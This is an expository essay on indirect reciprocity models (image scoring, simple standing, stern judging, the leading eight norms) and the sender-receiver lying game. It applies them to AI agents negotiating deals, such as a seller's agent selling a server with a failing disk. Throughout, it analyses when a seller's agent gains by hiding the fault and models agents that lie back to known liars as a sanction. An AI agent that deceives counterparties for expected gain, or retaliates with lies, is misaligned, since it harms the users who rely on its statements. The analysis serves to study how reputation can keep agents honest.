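# Indirect Reciprocity and Honesty Among AI Agents: Image Scoring, Standing and Stern Judging

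## The reputation game, stated for telling the truth

Indirect reciprocity can reward good conduct among individuals who may never meet twice. The reward comes from third parties who act on what they have seen or heard about how someone treated others, whereas in direct reciprocity it comes from the person who was helped. For example, strangers deal fairly with a trader who is known for dealing fairly with others. Biologists, economists and physicists have worked out most of the theory since the late 1990s, largely to explain how humans cooperate on such a large scale. The theory centres on a small family of games with payoffs simple enough to work out by hand.

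The same games apply to honesty because telling the truth, like helping, often leaves the speaker worse off and the listener better off. A population that rewards truth-telling through reputation might therefore keep its members truthful even where nobody has grounds to trust a stranger's character. Here the population is AI agents, which are programs, usually running on language models, that act and negotiate for their users. Suppose two agents are negotiating the sale of a used server. The seller's agent knows that the machine has a failing disk, and the buyer's agent can't inspect the machine before it pays. The two agents have never dealt with each other before and don't expect to again. What reason could the seller's agent have to mention the disk?

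### The donation game

Theorists model situations like this with the donation game. Two members of a large population meet at random, one as donor and one as recipient. The donor can give the recipient a benefit b at a smaller cost c to itself, or it can refuse, in which case neither gains or loses anything. Suppose c is 1 and b is 3. Helping then leaves the pair 2 units better off in total, but a donor who plays only once does better by refusing, because refusing saves it 1 unit and the recipient will never be able to repay it. If everyone reasons this way, everyone ends up with 0, whereas if everyone helped, an agent would be 2 units ahead after one turn in each role.

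Agents escape this trap if they play many games against different partners and carry a reputation from one game to the next. In the standard version, which goes back to 2004 work by Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa, a reputation is either good or bad, and there are two kinds of rules. An action rule is an agent's policy for treating a partner, given the partner's reputation; the usual one is to help good partners and refuse bad ones. An assessment rule, or norm, determines how observers update the donor's reputation based on the donor's conduct. In the marketplace example, the seller's agent follows an action rule, while the marketplace uses an assessment rule to rate sellers.

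### How observers judge

Norms differ in how much the observers take into account. Under a first-order norm, they consider only the act. The one that matters here is image scoring, under which helping earns a good reputation and refusing earns a bad one, whoever the partner was. An agent therefore gets a bad reputation even for refusing to help a cheat. According to *Effect of assessment error and private information on stern-judging in indirect reciprocity* (2013), this inconsistency prevents stable cooperation.

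Under a second-order norm, observers consider both the act and the recipient's reputation. (This is unrelated to second-order free-riding, the term under which economists discuss punishing those who fail to punish.) An observer can then excuse a refusal when the partner deserved it. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) calls this justified punishment.

An agent can help or refuse a partner whose reputation is good or bad, which gives four cases to judge. The four norms that researchers usually compare all count helping a good partner as good and refusing one as bad. They differ only over partners with a bad reputation, where they cover all four possible ways of judging help and refusal.

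| Norm | Donor helps a bad partner | Donor refuses a bad partner |
|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | good | bad |
| Simple standing | good | good |
| Stern judging | bad | good |
| Shunning | bad | bad |

Under a third-order norm, observers also consider the donor's own earlier reputation. Ohtsuki and Iwasa examined all the norms of this type and found eight, now known as the leading eight, that keep cooperation high and stable. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) lists simple standing and stern judging among them.

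Reputations can be public or private. With a public record, all agents share one reputation for each agent. In *Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback* (2026), for example, one randomly chosen member of a group watches the donor, judges it and broadcasts the judgment, so the whole group holds the same view. With private assessment, each observer keeps its own opinion, and opinions can drift apart. *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity* (2023) uses this setup, with every individual watching every interaction and updating its own record of reputations. A marketplace with one rating per seller is close to the public case, while agents that each rely on their own memory of past dealings are closer to the private one. Both the stability of the leading eight and the arithmetic below depend on the public record.

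A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone uses it, it earns more than any rare alternative. The idea applies to AI agents if they copy what pays, or if developers replace agents that lose money. Glynatsi and colleagues use a strict version, in which a tiny minority that behaves differently must earn strictly less than the majority. They point out that with a public record, the judging happens outside any single agent, so a rare deviant can change its own conduct but not the rules for judging it. This fits a seller's agent on someone else's platform reasonably well. However, the test doesn't check whether a rival way of judging could spread, and it considers only one deviant strategy at a time.

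### How accurate the record has to be

Kim and Murase (2025) distinguish three kinds of error in *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity*. In an execution error, which they call an "implementation error", the donor means to help but the help doesn't arrive. In a perception error, the observers misread the act, for example by seeing a refusal as help. In an assessment error, they see the act correctly but assign the wrong reputation. The last two are easy to confuse, and *Response of social norms to individual differences in error-proneness* (2025) illustrates the difference with an observer that cooperates unconditionally. Misperceiving the act doesn't change this observer's verdict, but an assessment error reverses it.

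Assessment errors are the simplest to analyze. Suppose a share m of all assessments is wrong and a donor faces a good partner. If the donor helps, it loses c and gets a good record with probability 1 − m. If it refuses, it loses nothing and gets a good record only by mistake, with probability m. Helping therefore raises the chance of a good record by (1 − m) − m = 1 − 2m.

What is a good record worth? Under a second-order norm each verdict replaces the previous one, whatever it was, so a record lasts only until the agent's next turn as donor. Agents are recipients as often as they are donors, and so on average an agent will be a recipient once in the meantime. On that occasion a good record brings it b and a bad record brings it nothing. Helping is worth the cost, then, when (1 − 2m) × b is greater than c. Writing q for 1 − 2m gives the condition in its usual form:

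q > c/b

For helping to be worthwhile, observers must distinguish good agents from bad with an accuracy q greater than the ratio of cost to benefit, c/b. Kim and Murase describe q as the probability that the observers update a reputation properly, with a coin toss deciding it the rest of the time, so q is not the share of correct verdicts. If 20 percent of verdicts are wrong, q is 0.6, because errors take credit from agents that helped and also give it to agents that refused. At an error rate of m = 0.5, the record is pure noise and q is 0. With b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold is one third, so helping is still worthwhile when the record is wrong about almost one agent in three. *Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback* uses an error rate of 2 percent, which gives a q of 0.96, and at that level helping is worthwhile for almost any b above c.

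That condition covers only good partners. For the whole arrangement to hold, agents must also have no incentive to help bad partners. Otherwise they would stop withholding help, and a bad record would have no consequences. Stern judging and simple standing meet this second requirement because neither rewards a donor more for helping a bad partner than for refusing. Image scoring does, so it fails the requirement.

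The other two errors raise the threshold in much the same way. For simple standing and stern judging, Kim and Murase give the combined requirement that b/c exceed 1/[(1 − 2m)(1 − e)(1 − d)], where e is the rate at which intended help fails and d is the rate at which observers see a refusal as help. Failed help raises the threshold because it makes a good reputation worth less, and misread refusals raise it because a donor that refuses may get credit anyway. If all three rates are 10 percent, the denominator is about 0.65 and b/c must exceed about 1.54, which the ratio of 3 easily does.

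Kim and Murase compare two ways that information can be missing rather than wrong. In the first, observers see only some of the donor's acts, and the old reputation stays in place when they miss one. This doesn't change when helping is worthwhile. If observers see only half of all acts, each verdict lasts twice as long and so matters twice as much, which exactly offsets the lower chance of being seen. In the second, the record exists but is sometimes unavailable to the next donor, and everyone treats the agent's reputation as unknown. Cooperation then survives only if donors treat unknown agents like good ones, so a bad agent escapes punishment when its record is unavailable. This reduces the stake in having a good reputation from b to b times the probability that the record is available.

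The third number needed for the sale is w, the probability that someone reads an agent's record and acts on it at the agent's next turn. If w is 0.9, the stake falls from 3 to 2.7, still well above the cost of 1. If a fraction m of records is also wrong, the same reasoning gives 0.9 × (1 − 2m) × 3 > 1, which holds when m is below about 31 percent.

The cancellation for unseen acts holds only if agents stay in the population long enough for a bad record to affect how others treat them, and only if that record is public. Kim and Murase note that when opinions are private, observers agree less as they see fewer acts, which destabilises cooperation.

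### Telling the truth as a donation

In the server example, the seller's agent is the donor, and disclosing the failing disk is the help. The seller gives up the extra unit it would have earned by staying quiet and charging full price, so c is 1. The buyer's agent gains 3 units, 1 by not overpaying and 2 by avoiding the damage from putting data on a disk that is about to fail.

Work in evolutionary psychology supports treating a forgone gain as a cost. Heintz, Karabegovic and Molnar (2016), in *The Co-evolution of Honesty and Strategic Vigilance*, describe honest choices as carrying an opportunity cost, because the honest party passes up a benefit to avoid depriving someone else of what a rule entitles them to. They also count behaviour other than truth-telling as honest, such as not stealing, but most of their evidence concerns lying when there is an incentive to lie.

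Hiding the disk gains the seller 1 unit today. The next time the seller's agent needs something from a stranger, perhaps when buying a network switch whose condition only the other side knows, there is a 0.9 chance that the stranger has read its record and treats it as a known liar, an agent whose current shared record is bad because observers judged that it lied. If that happens, the seller loses 3 units. The expected loss is therefore 2.7, and honesty is better by 1.7 if the record is always accurate. If one verdict in ten is wrong, the expected loss falls to 2.16 and honesty is still better by 1.16.

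Reputation in this basic form can deter a lie only if the buyer loses more than the seller gains. Suppose the disk were merely slow, and hiding this moved 1 unit from buyer to seller with no further harm. Then b equals c, the condition becomes q > 1, and no record is accurate enough. Deterring a lie that only transfers money would require at least a penalty larger than the harm the lie did.

### Where the translation strains

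In the donation game, a recipient knows at once when it gets no help. A buyer may not notice a lie, because the disk may fail only after three months or after the buyer has sold the machine on, or the buyer may blame its own handling. How much this matters depends on what the record shows in the meantime. If a marketplace leaves a seller's reputation unchanged until someone has verified the sale, undiscovered lies resemble the unseen acts in Kim and Murase's model and do little harm. But a buyer that hasn't noticed anything will usually report a satisfactory purchase, which gives the liar credit for honesty. That is a perception error, and it reduces the stake. With the numbers above, lying stops being worthwhile only if buyers discover a hidden fault more than 37 percent of the time, since 0.9 × 0.37 × 3 is about 1.

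Discovering a lie late can be as bad as never discovering it. In the basic model, each verdict replaces the last, so if the disk fails after the seller has made another, honest sale, the verdict on the earlier sale can no longer be corrected. A real marketplace could reopen old verdicts, but it would need a rule that the donation game lacks, and that rule would still miss sellers that had already left.

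A seller's agent that misreads its diagnostics and reports in good faith that the disk is sound has said something false without lying. In the game this is an execution error, where the donor meant to help but failed. Observers who judge by how the purchase turned out will record a lie, and the buyer can't easily correct them.

A recipient in the donation game also has nothing to decide, whereas a buyer decides whether to believe the seller. The payoffs depend on that decision as much as on what the seller says. If the buyer rejects a true statement, the seller still gives up its extra unit and the buyer may gain nothing. The seller earns nothing from a lie that the buyer detects.

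Buyers also choose their sellers, whereas donors and recipients meet at random. Heintz and colleagues use the term "strategic vigilance" for people's capacities to predict whether a potential partner is likely to cooperate, and they argue that honesty evolved largely to convince vigilant partners. Among other evidence, they cite the Martu, an Aboriginal people of Western Australia, who most often chose to hunt with those who shared the most, not with the most skilled hunters. Where agents can pick partners this way, a liar with a bad record can lose all the deals that others would have offered it, which may be worth far more than a single b.

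Heintz and colleagues point out a weakness in the kind of agent modelled so far, which behaves well only when the expected gain to reputation exceeds the cost. They call this a calculated Machiavellian strategy. Such an agent acts on its own estimate of w, which can be wrong. If the true chance is 0.9 but the seller's agent estimates 0.3, it expects a loss of 0.9 against a gain of 1 and hides the disk. Heintz and colleagues think humans have a direct preference for a good name partly because it spares them some of these misjudgements. This is a hypothesis about human evolution, and AI agents may not acquire such a preference by the same route.

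Sanctions are the hardest part of the game to restate for truth-telling. A sanction is any treatment that leaves an agent worse off for having a bad record, and the agent that applies it is the punisher. In the donation game the offence and the sanction are the same act, a refusal to help. If helping means telling the truth, then the literal counterpart of refusing to help a bad partner is lying to it. Under stern judging, a seller that tells a known liar the truth about a failing disk would then earn a bad reputation. Few people would want AI agents to follow such a rule, and other sanctions exist, such as refusing to deal at all. But if the sanction is a different act from the offence, observers must judge it separately, and the table of norms above has no column for that.

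The arithmetic is easier to adapt than the norms. The 3 in the seller's calculation is what the seller loses by having a bad record, which needn't equal the harm the lie did. Kim and Murase consider costly punishment, where the punisher gives up α to take β away from a bad agent. A liar then loses b + β compared with an honest agent, and cooperation can be stable when w(b + β) is greater than both c and α. In their example, the punisher gives up half of c and the target loses 4c. For the server, that punishment would raise the stake from 3 to 7, so the record would need to be available only one time in seven instead of one time in three.

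The liar's side of the market also matters. Being lied to in return works as a penalty only if the seller's agent will sooner or later be the party that lacks information. An agent that only sells is never in that position, so it has to be penalized as a seller, through lost customers or lower prices.

### Lying without a reputation

Economists study lying with the sender-receiver game, which does give the listener a choice. In a version by Sanjiv Erat and Uri Gneezy, the sender rolls a six-sided die in private and tells the receiver, truthfully or not, what number came up. The receiver then guesses the number. If the guess is right, both get a baseline payoff, which can be set to 0. If it is wrong, the sender gets s and the receiver gets r, either of which can be positive or negative. The receiver guesses the reported number if it believes the message and otherwise picks at random from the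 other five.

| | Receiver believes | Receiver doesn't believe |
|---|---|---|
| Sender tells the truth | 0, 0 | s, r |
| Sender lies | s, r | 4/5 s, 4/5 r |

Each cell lists the sender's payoff, then the receiver's. The fraction appears because a receiver that rejects a false number still has a one-in-five chance of guessing the true one.

The signs of s and r sort lies into four kinds. A black lie benefits the sender and harms the receiver, such as hiding the disk (s = 1, r = −3). An altruistic white lie harms the sender and benefits the receiver, as when the seller invents a scratch to justify a discount for a buyer short of money. A Pareto white lie benefits both. For example, the seller's agent might exaggerate a deadline, which speeds up a deal that suits both sides. A spiteful lie harms both, as when the seller falsely criticizes a machine in good condition and loses a sale that would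 have suited both sides.

For black lies, no pair of pure strategies is stable. When buyers believe, sellers do best to lie, and buyers then do best not to believe. Once buyers stop believing, sellers do better with the truth, because a buyer who rejects a true message is always misled, while one who rejects a lie is misled only four times in five. Buyers should then believe again. The only equilibrium is a mixed one, in which sellers tell the truth one time in six and buyers believe one time in six. With six possible numbers, a message that is true one time in six carries no more information than a random number.

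The six-sided die is a poor model of the server because a disk is either failing or it isn't. With only two possibilities, a buyer that rejects a lie lands on the truth, so the 4/5 becomes 0. In equilibrium, messages are true half the time and believed half the time, so they again convey nothing. The six-sided version better fits a machine that could have many different faults.

Capraro, Perc and Vilone (2019), in *The evolution of lying in well-mixed populations*, simulated 500 to 1,000 players, each with a fixed policy as sender and another as receiver. Players met at random, added up their payoffs over a few games, and then tended to copy others who had done better. Nobody had a reputation. Where lies were spiteful, the whole population became truthful and believing, as one would expect when lying hurts the liar. Where lies were Pareto white, every mix of lying and believing turned up,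 depending on the exact payoffs. For black lies and altruistic white lies, most senders ended up lying and most receivers ended up not believing them. The strategy of telling the truth and believing others vanished except where lies were spiteful. So in a market without reputations, where any agent can meet any other and gain by hiding a fault, sellers tend to end up lying and buyers tend to ignore what sellers say.

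Honesty does a little better when players deal mostly with a fixed set of neighbours. Capraro, Perc and Vilone (2020), in *Lying on networks*, ran the same game on a ring and on small-world networks, which are mostly local with a few long-distance links. Black lies became less common there, though mainly where the sender gained less than the receiver lost. The server sale meets that condition. Dividing its numbers by three gives a gain of 0.33 against a loss of 1, which is close to a case they report in detail, a gain of 0.2 against a loss of 1. In that case the truthful and believing policy disappeared in the well-mixed population, but on the networks its share was around 0.1, and close to 0.2 on one of them. Every run ended with the whole population using a single policy, so a share of 0.1 means that about one simulated population in ten became honest.

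Lies often reach many listeners at once. *Evolution of honesty in higher-order social networks* (Kumar, Chowdhary and colleagues, 2021) extended the game to one sender and a group of receivers, whose payoffs depend on how many of the others believe the lie. In groups of four, when receivers who saw through the lie gained from others' mistakes and the deceived lost further, the truthful and believing policy reached a level of almost 70 percent under the most favourable parameters. That level fell as groups grew and was close to zero in groups of ten or more. On contact networks from a school, an office and other real settings, the policy survived at levels from about 17 percent to above 60 percent. These results are encouraging for small, stable circles of agents, but much less so for an open marketplace.

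Capraro and colleagues review older models of animal signalling that suggest what else might help. In these models, a needy animal signals to a relative that may or may not share its food. Honest signals can evolve if signalling places enough of a burden on the signaller. In a later model, punishment can keep signals honest even when signalling is little or no burden, provided the two parties' interests conflict only moderately. Messages between AI agents place almost no burden on the sender, so that burden is unlikely to keep them honest. The simulations on networks included neither punishment nor reward, which Capraro and colleagues list, along with reputation, among the mechanisms to try next.

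## Image scoring: judging the act alone

Image scoring is the simplest of the four norms. Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, used it to show that cooperation could evolve among individuals who never meet the same partner twice. Every player in their model has an image score that everyone can see. It starts at 0, goes up by 1 each time the player helps as a donor and goes down by 1 each time the player refuses. Being helped or refused as a recipient doesn't change it.

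Each player's strategy is a number, k, and the player helps only partners whose score is at least k. Scores range from −5 to +5 and k from −5 to +6, so a player with k = −5 helps everybody and one with k = +6 helps nobody. A player with k = 0 helps newcomers but not anyone whose refusals outnumber their acts of help.

### What evolved

The simulated population had 100 players. In each generation the program drew 125 random pairs of donor and recipient, so a player took part in 2.5 games on average. Helping lowered the donor's payoff by 0.1 and raised the recipient's by 1. At the end of a generation, players left offspring in proportion to their total payoff, and the offspring inherited the strategy but started with a score of 0. The first generation had a random mix of strategies. By generation 150 nearly everyone played k = 0, the strictest strategy that still helps newcomers, and by generation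 166 every other strategy had died out.

Cooperation was less stable once Nowak and Sigmund allowed mutation. They gave each offspring a one-in-a-thousand chance of a random strategy, raised the number of pairs to 300 and ran the simulation for ten million generations. The population went through cycles. Discriminators, who help only partners with a good enough score, slowly gave way to players who help almost anyone. Defectors, who never help, then spread by exploiting them, until discriminators displaced the defectors and the cycle started again. When Nowak and Sigmund left out unconditional helpers, cooperation lasted much longer.

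Cooperation also fell when a smaller share of players saw each act. With about ten onlookers per game, strategies that help newcomers made up 90 percent of a population of 20, 47 percent of a population of 50 and only 18 percent of a population of 100. Agents face this problem if they rely on what they happen to have seen, but not if their marketplace keeps one shared record.

Nowak and Sigmund also solved a version with only two scores, good and bad, where a player's last act as donor decides the score. Discriminators can resist defectors in this version only if q > c/b, the same inequality as in the previous section, except that q is now the probability that a donor knows the partner's score. The average number of rounds must also exceed (bq + c)/(bq − c), so that a bad score has time to affect the player who earned it. In the server example, with b = 3, c = 1 and q = 0.9, the threshold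 is about 2.2 rounds. This calculation includes only discriminators and defectors, and leaves out the players who help everyone, who started the trouble in the simulations.

### A record of truths and lies

Applied to honesty, the model raises an agent's score by 1 when it tells a partner the truth and lowers it by 1 when it lies. An agent with k = 0 tells the truth to anyone with a score of 0 or more and lies to anyone below 0. If the seller's agent hides the failing disk in its first deal, its score drops to −1. If it later asks a k = 0 agent whether a used network switch works, that agent lies to it.

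Image scoring needs a rule for silence. The seller's agent might leave out the fault without ever claiming that the disk is sound. If observers don't penalise this, they excuse the original offence, so the record has to count withholding a known fault as a lie. But image scoring ignores who the listener was, so the record must then also count withholding the truth from a known liar as a lie.

Another problem is that telling the truth often requires no sacrifice. In the donation game, every act of help costs the donor c, whereas a seller with a sound machine gives up nothing by describing it accurately. An agent could collect dozens of points this way and use them to offset one profitable lie. A marketplace could avoid this by scoring only statements that went against the speaker's interest, but it would have to know which ones did.

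### Why sanctioning a liar loses money

Now suppose the seller's agent has a clean record and the buyer is a known liar. Lying to this buyer about the disk saves the seller's agent 1 but gives it a bad record, which loses it 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 on average. Sanctioning the liar this way therefore leaves the agent 1.7 worse off, the same loss as from cheating an honest buyer, because observers score both acts the same way.

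An agent that tells everyone the truth never takes this loss. Its advantage depends on how many known liars it meets. If nobody lied or made mistakes, the two policies would earn the same. But mistakes keep creating known liars even when every agent means well. If 5 percent of intended truths come out false, as when a seller's agent misreads its diagnostics, and every agent sanctions known liars, then an agent that makes a mistake gets a bad record. The next agent to read that record lies back and gets a bad record itself, and its own next partner may do the same to it.

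An agent ends its turn with a good record if it either didn't read its partner's record (a 0.1 chance) or read it and found it good, and its own statement then came out right. If G is the share of agents with good records, then G = 0.95 × (0.1 + 0.9G), so G is about 66 percent. About a third of the agents therefore have records as liars, although none set out to cheat and only one in twenty attempts to tell the truth failed. In this population, a sanctioning agent nets about 1.3 units from one turn in each role, while a lone agent that always tries to tell the truth nets about 1.8.

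If agents copy strategies with higher payoffs, unconditional truth-tellers will spread, and each agent that stops sanctioning makes lying a little safer for everyone. Leaving mistakes aside, a bad record lowers an agent's payoff by 2.7x on average when only a share x of agents act on it. This loss falls below 1 once x is under about 37 percent, and agents then gain by lying to anyone. They also gain by sanctioning known liars, but this no longer helps because they gain by cheating honest agents too.

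### The criticisms

Nowak and Sigmund knew that a discriminator lowers its own score when it refuses to help. Leimar and Hammerstein (2001), in *Evolution of cooperation through indirect reciprocity*, asked why image scoring had done best in the simulations when analysis showed that using it wasn't in an individual's interest. They pointed out that the simulations followed a single small group with no gene flow, meaning that no migrants brought in strategies from outside. In a small closed group, a strategy can become universal by luck even if it does slightly worse than its rivals. Biologists call this genetic drift, and Leimar and Hammerstein argued that it accounted for much of Nowak and Sigmund's result.

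The simulations make this plausible. A player can lose help because of a refusal only if the program picks that player first as a donor and later as a recipient. Nowak and Sigmund put the chance of that at one in four for a player that plays two games in its life. Discriminators therefore often died before they could lose help for refusing others, which left more of the outcome to luck. An AI agent that makes thousands of deals from one account would lose help after nearly every refusal.

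Panchanathan and Boyd (2003), in *A tale of two defectors*, added errors to the analysis and concluded that image scoring can't sustain indirect reciprocity. Without errors, a mixed population of discriminators and unconditional helpers can keep defectors out if it contains enough discriminators. With errors there is always somebody to refuse, so discriminators keep losing points for refusing, and their share falls until defectors can invade. Panchanathan and Boyd found that cooperation is evolutionarily stable under a standing strategy, which excuses the refusal of a bad partner but requires observers to know more than what the donor did.

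These results don't cover every kind of score. Berger and Grüne (2016), in *On the stability of cooperation under indirect reciprocity with first-order information*, point out that the finding about errors comes from binary scoring, "the simplest possible case", where a record is either good or bad. With binary scores, even small errors destabilise any cooperative regime.

### Mixed populations and longer scores

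Nowak and Sigmund's defence is that a population needn't consist only of discriminators. They analysed a two-round game in which discriminators help everyone in the first round and then refuse those who refused. With the server's payoffs, restated for lying, the fate of a few newly arrived liars depends on the share of sanctioning agents. The liars fail to spread if that share is above two thirds and take over if it is below one half. Between these thresholds, the liars multiply for a while, but sanctioning agents also replace some of the unconditional truth-tellers. The liars then die out, leaving a larger share of sanctioning agents than before. Liars therefore succeed only if they arrive so rarely that the share of sanctioning agents can drift below one half between arrivals.

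The short lifetime favours the sanctioning agents here, since they first refuse someone in the last round, when their own score no longer matters. Nowak and Sigmund report essentially the same behaviour with more rounds. By their payoff formulas, with four rounds, a few liars can't spread as long as more than 44 percent of agents sanction, and sanctioning agents earn more than unconditional truth-tellers as long as they make up less than 58 percent. Between those two figures, occasional liars fail and also raise the share of sanctioning agents. But as the number of rounds grows, both figures approach c/b, here one third, and the range between them disappears. So Nowak and Sigmund's defence works for short-lived agents but gives little protection where agents keep their records for a long time.

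When scores can take many values, an agent can sometimes punish others without losing help itself. An agent with a score of +3 can lie to a known liar and drop to +2 without any k = 0 agent treating it differently. Nowak and Sigmund also simulated players who consider their own score, for example by helping anyone while that score is low. In those runs, 70 to 80 percent of games ended in help, although players who never help were the most common single type. *The Evolution of Morals under Indirect Reciprocity* (Gaudeul, Keser and Müller, 2019) cites 2011 work by Ulrich Berger in which a tolerant scoring rule lets cooperation evolve without any information about the partner's partner. The problem for honesty is that a high score protects an agent whatever kind of lie it tells, so the agent with a score of +3 can cheat an honest buyer just as safely.

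### Simple records in two-sided deals

Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019), in *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity*, give the most exact account of what a record of an agent's own acts can achieve. They accept the central criticism of image scoring, that it never gives agents a positive reason to sanction. A partner's score has no effect on what an agent earns later, so an agent would help some partners and refuse others only if it were indifferent between helping and refusing. Clark and colleagues looked for conditions under which agents would have a reason to sanction.

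They use the prisoner's dilemma, where both sides act at once and each can cooperate or defect. Payoffs are scaled so that each side gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. An agent that defects on a cooperator gets 1 + g, and an agent that cooperates with a defector gets −l. So g is the gain from cheating a partner who cooperates, and l is the loss from cooperating with a partner who cheats. Each agent's record counts its defections, with a small chance that an act of cooperation also goes down as a defection. A record is good while the count is below a limit K, and two agents cooperate only if both their records are good. Clark and colleagues call this strategy GrimK. It can hold up as a strict equilibrium, where following it is better than any alternative at every possible record, if and only if

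g < l/(1 + l)

When agents live long and errors are rare, this condition follows from two temptations. An agent one defection away from a bad record may be tempted to cooperate with a partner whose record is already bad, although GrimK requires it to defect. It will defect only if the loss from cooperating, l, exceeds the value of keeping its good record. If a share μ of agents have good records, keeping the record would bring the agent an average of μ/(1 − μ) more cooperative deals before it met the next bad partner. So l must exceed μ/(1 − μ), which means that μ must be less than l/(1 + l). An agent with a clean record can defect without immediately getting a bad record, so it may be tempted to cheat good partners. It refrains only if μ is greater than g. Both requirements can hold only if g is less than l/(1 + l).

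The donation game fails this test at any payoffs. If each player can give up c to provide the other with b, then g and l both equal c/(b − c), because withholding help saves c whatever the other player does. With b = 3 and c = 1, both are 0.5, but the test would require g to be below one third. Clark and colleagues show that no strategy based only on an agent's own record can robustly support cooperation when l is no greater than g. Most of the literature relies on the donation game, which they describe as a knife-edge case that hides this distinction.

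Simple records could therefore work for honesty where an agent loses much more by telling the truth to a liar than to an honest partner. Suppose each of two agents loses 1 unit by disclosing a fact that is worth 3 to the other. Mutual honesty leaves each of them 2 ahead, and g is 0.5. The condition then requires l to be above 1, so an agent would have to lose more than 2 units by being honest with a liar. Price negotiations may sometimes meet this condition, since an agent that reveals its true limit to a bluffing partner can lose most of the gains from the deal. The sale of a server with a failing disk does not, because the seller loses 1 unit by disclosing the fault, whoever the buyer is.

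Even where the condition holds, many agents end up with bad records. The maximum share of cooperators, for long-lived agents and rare errors, is l/(1 + l). With g = 0.5 and l = 2.5, this is about 71 percent, so nearly three agents in ten have bad records at any time. Under GrimK a record never improves, so these agents receive no cooperation until they leave the population. Clark and colleagues found that letting cooperation repair a record doesn't raise the maximum. K also has to be chosen carefully, because if it is too low, errors alone give most long-lived agents bad records, and if it is too high, agents with clean records can cheat for a long time before their records turn bad.

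### What still speaks for image scoring

The case for image scoring is mainly practical. A marketplace needs to store only one number per agent, and it can update that number without looking up anything about the partner. Clark and colleagues point out that under standing, the verdict on an agent depends on its partner's standing, which depends on how that partner treated its own partners, and so on without end. A shared record of past verdicts saves observers from retracing this chain, but any mistake in the chain still affects later verdicts. Nowak and Sigmund note that standing strategies are vulnerable to errors of perception. Image scoring avoids one source of such errors, because observers who disagree about the partner can still agree about the act.

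An image score is hard to dispute because a technician and a message log can settle whether the disk was failing and whether the seller's agent disclosed it. A norm that excuses punishers also requires someone to judge, in every case, whether the buyer deserved to be lied to, which is a different sort of question. A dishonest agent would then have good reason to get its victims listed as liars before lying to them, then claim the excuse. Image scoring allows no such excuse, which is one reason it suits platforms that rate AI sellers on what they told their customers.

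Refusing help based only on a partner's last act can also survive alongside strategies that use more information. Gaudeul and colleagues studied 16 strategies that respond to a partner's last act and to what that partner's previous partner had done, with errors in both action and perception. Only two stable outcomes supported cooperation. When helpers gave up little relative to what recipients gained, the population mixed unconditional helpers with players who refused only those who had refused a helper. When helpers gave up more, two other types joined them, one of which refused anyone who had refused last time, as an image scorer would. In a laboratory experiment, more than 75 percent of participants chose one of these four strategies. That figure includes the unconditional helpers, so it doesn't show how common image scoring is among people. In both outcomes, cooperation also depended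 on players who looked beyond the partner's last act.

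## Standing and stern judging: judging the act by its target

Image scoring fails because observers judge an agent that cheats an honest buyer the same as one that lies back to a known liar. Observers could tell these acts apart by also checking the record of the agent that heard the lie, as they do under the other three norms. The table restates all four norms for truth-telling.

| Norm | Truth to an agent with a good record | Lie to an agent with a good record | Truth to a known liar | Lie to a known liar |
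|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | good | bad | good | bad |
| Simple standing | good | bad | good | good |
| Stern judging | good | bad | bad | good |
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad |

The same table describes the donation game if "help" replaces "truth" and "refusal" replaces "lie". In the honesty setting, the sanction is always a lie in return.

### Sugden's standing and the leading eight

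The economist Robert Sugden proposed a norm of this kind in 1986, twelve years before Nowak and Sigmund published their simulations. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* (Milinski 2016) explains that under Sugden's norm everyone starts in good standing, and a person loses it by failing to help someone in good standing. Failing to help someone in bad standing leaves the donor's standing unchanged, so a donor who was already in bad standing stays there. Observers therefore need the donor's record as well as the recipient's. This makes Sugden's norm third-order, unlike simple standing, which leaves out the donor's record.

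Sugden started from an idea of fairness, whereas Ohtsuki and Iwasa listed every possible norm and tested them all. A third-order observer can face eight situations, since the donor may be good or bad, the recipient may be good or bad, and the donor may help or refuse. Each situation has two possible verdicts, so there are 2^8 = 256 assessment rules. A donor that knows its own record and the recipient's faces four situations, which gives 2^4 = 16 action rules. Sigmund (2015), in *Moral assessment and moral hazard in indirect reciprocity*, counts 4,096 combinations of assessment and action rules and remarks that most are nonsensical.

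Ohtsuki and Iwasa tested each assessment rule and found eight under which some action rule would keep cooperation high and also earn more than any rare alternative. Their analysis allowed for mistakes both in carrying out intended help and in reporting it.

Murase and Hilbe (2023), in *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic rules*, describe four principles that the leading eight share. Agents with good records help each other and keep their good records. An agent that refuses to help one with a good record gets a bad record. A good agent refuses to help a bad one and keeps its good record. A bad agent can apologise by helping a good one, and observers then restore its good record. Restated for honesty, these principles settle five of the eight verdicts. The other three all concern dealings with known liars, and each can go either way, which gives the 2^3 = 8 norms in the leading eight.

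| Norm | Good agent tells a known liar the truth | Known liar tells another the truth | Known liar lies to another |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 (Sugden's standing) | good | good | bad |
| L2 (consistent standing) | bad | good | bad |
| L3 (simple standing) | good | good | good |
| L4 | good | bad | good |
| L5 | bad | good | good |
| L6 (stern judging) | bad | bad | good |
| L7 (staying) | good | bad | bad |
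| L8 (judging) | bad | bad | bad |

All eight norms excuse a good agent that lies to a known liar. If the good agent tells the known liar the truth instead, it keeps its good record under four of the norms and loses it under the other four. Ohtsuki and Iwasa's search therefore shows that a population needs to excuse its punishers, but leaves open whether it should also penalise agents that decline to punish. When mistakes are very rare, all eight norms are stable whenever b is larger than c.

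Murase and Hilbe reanalyzed the same kind of model and found, besides the eight, sixteen more stable and cooperative norms, which they call the "secondary sixteen".

Ohtsuki and Iwasa tested only rival action rules. Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta (2013), in *Evolutionary stability and resistance to cheating in an indirect reciprocity model*, also tested rival ways of judging. Each observer judged by its own rule, so agents with different rules could disagree about the same agent. Testing all pairs of the 4,096 strategies would have taken more than 15 million comparisons, so they first looked for strategies that resisted every rival with the same assessment rule, then tested those against all the others. Every strategy that survived the first test survived the second, and the eight with the highest payoffs were the leading eight. However, their observers never misjudged what they saw, and disagreement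 caused by misjudgement is a serious problem for some of these norms.

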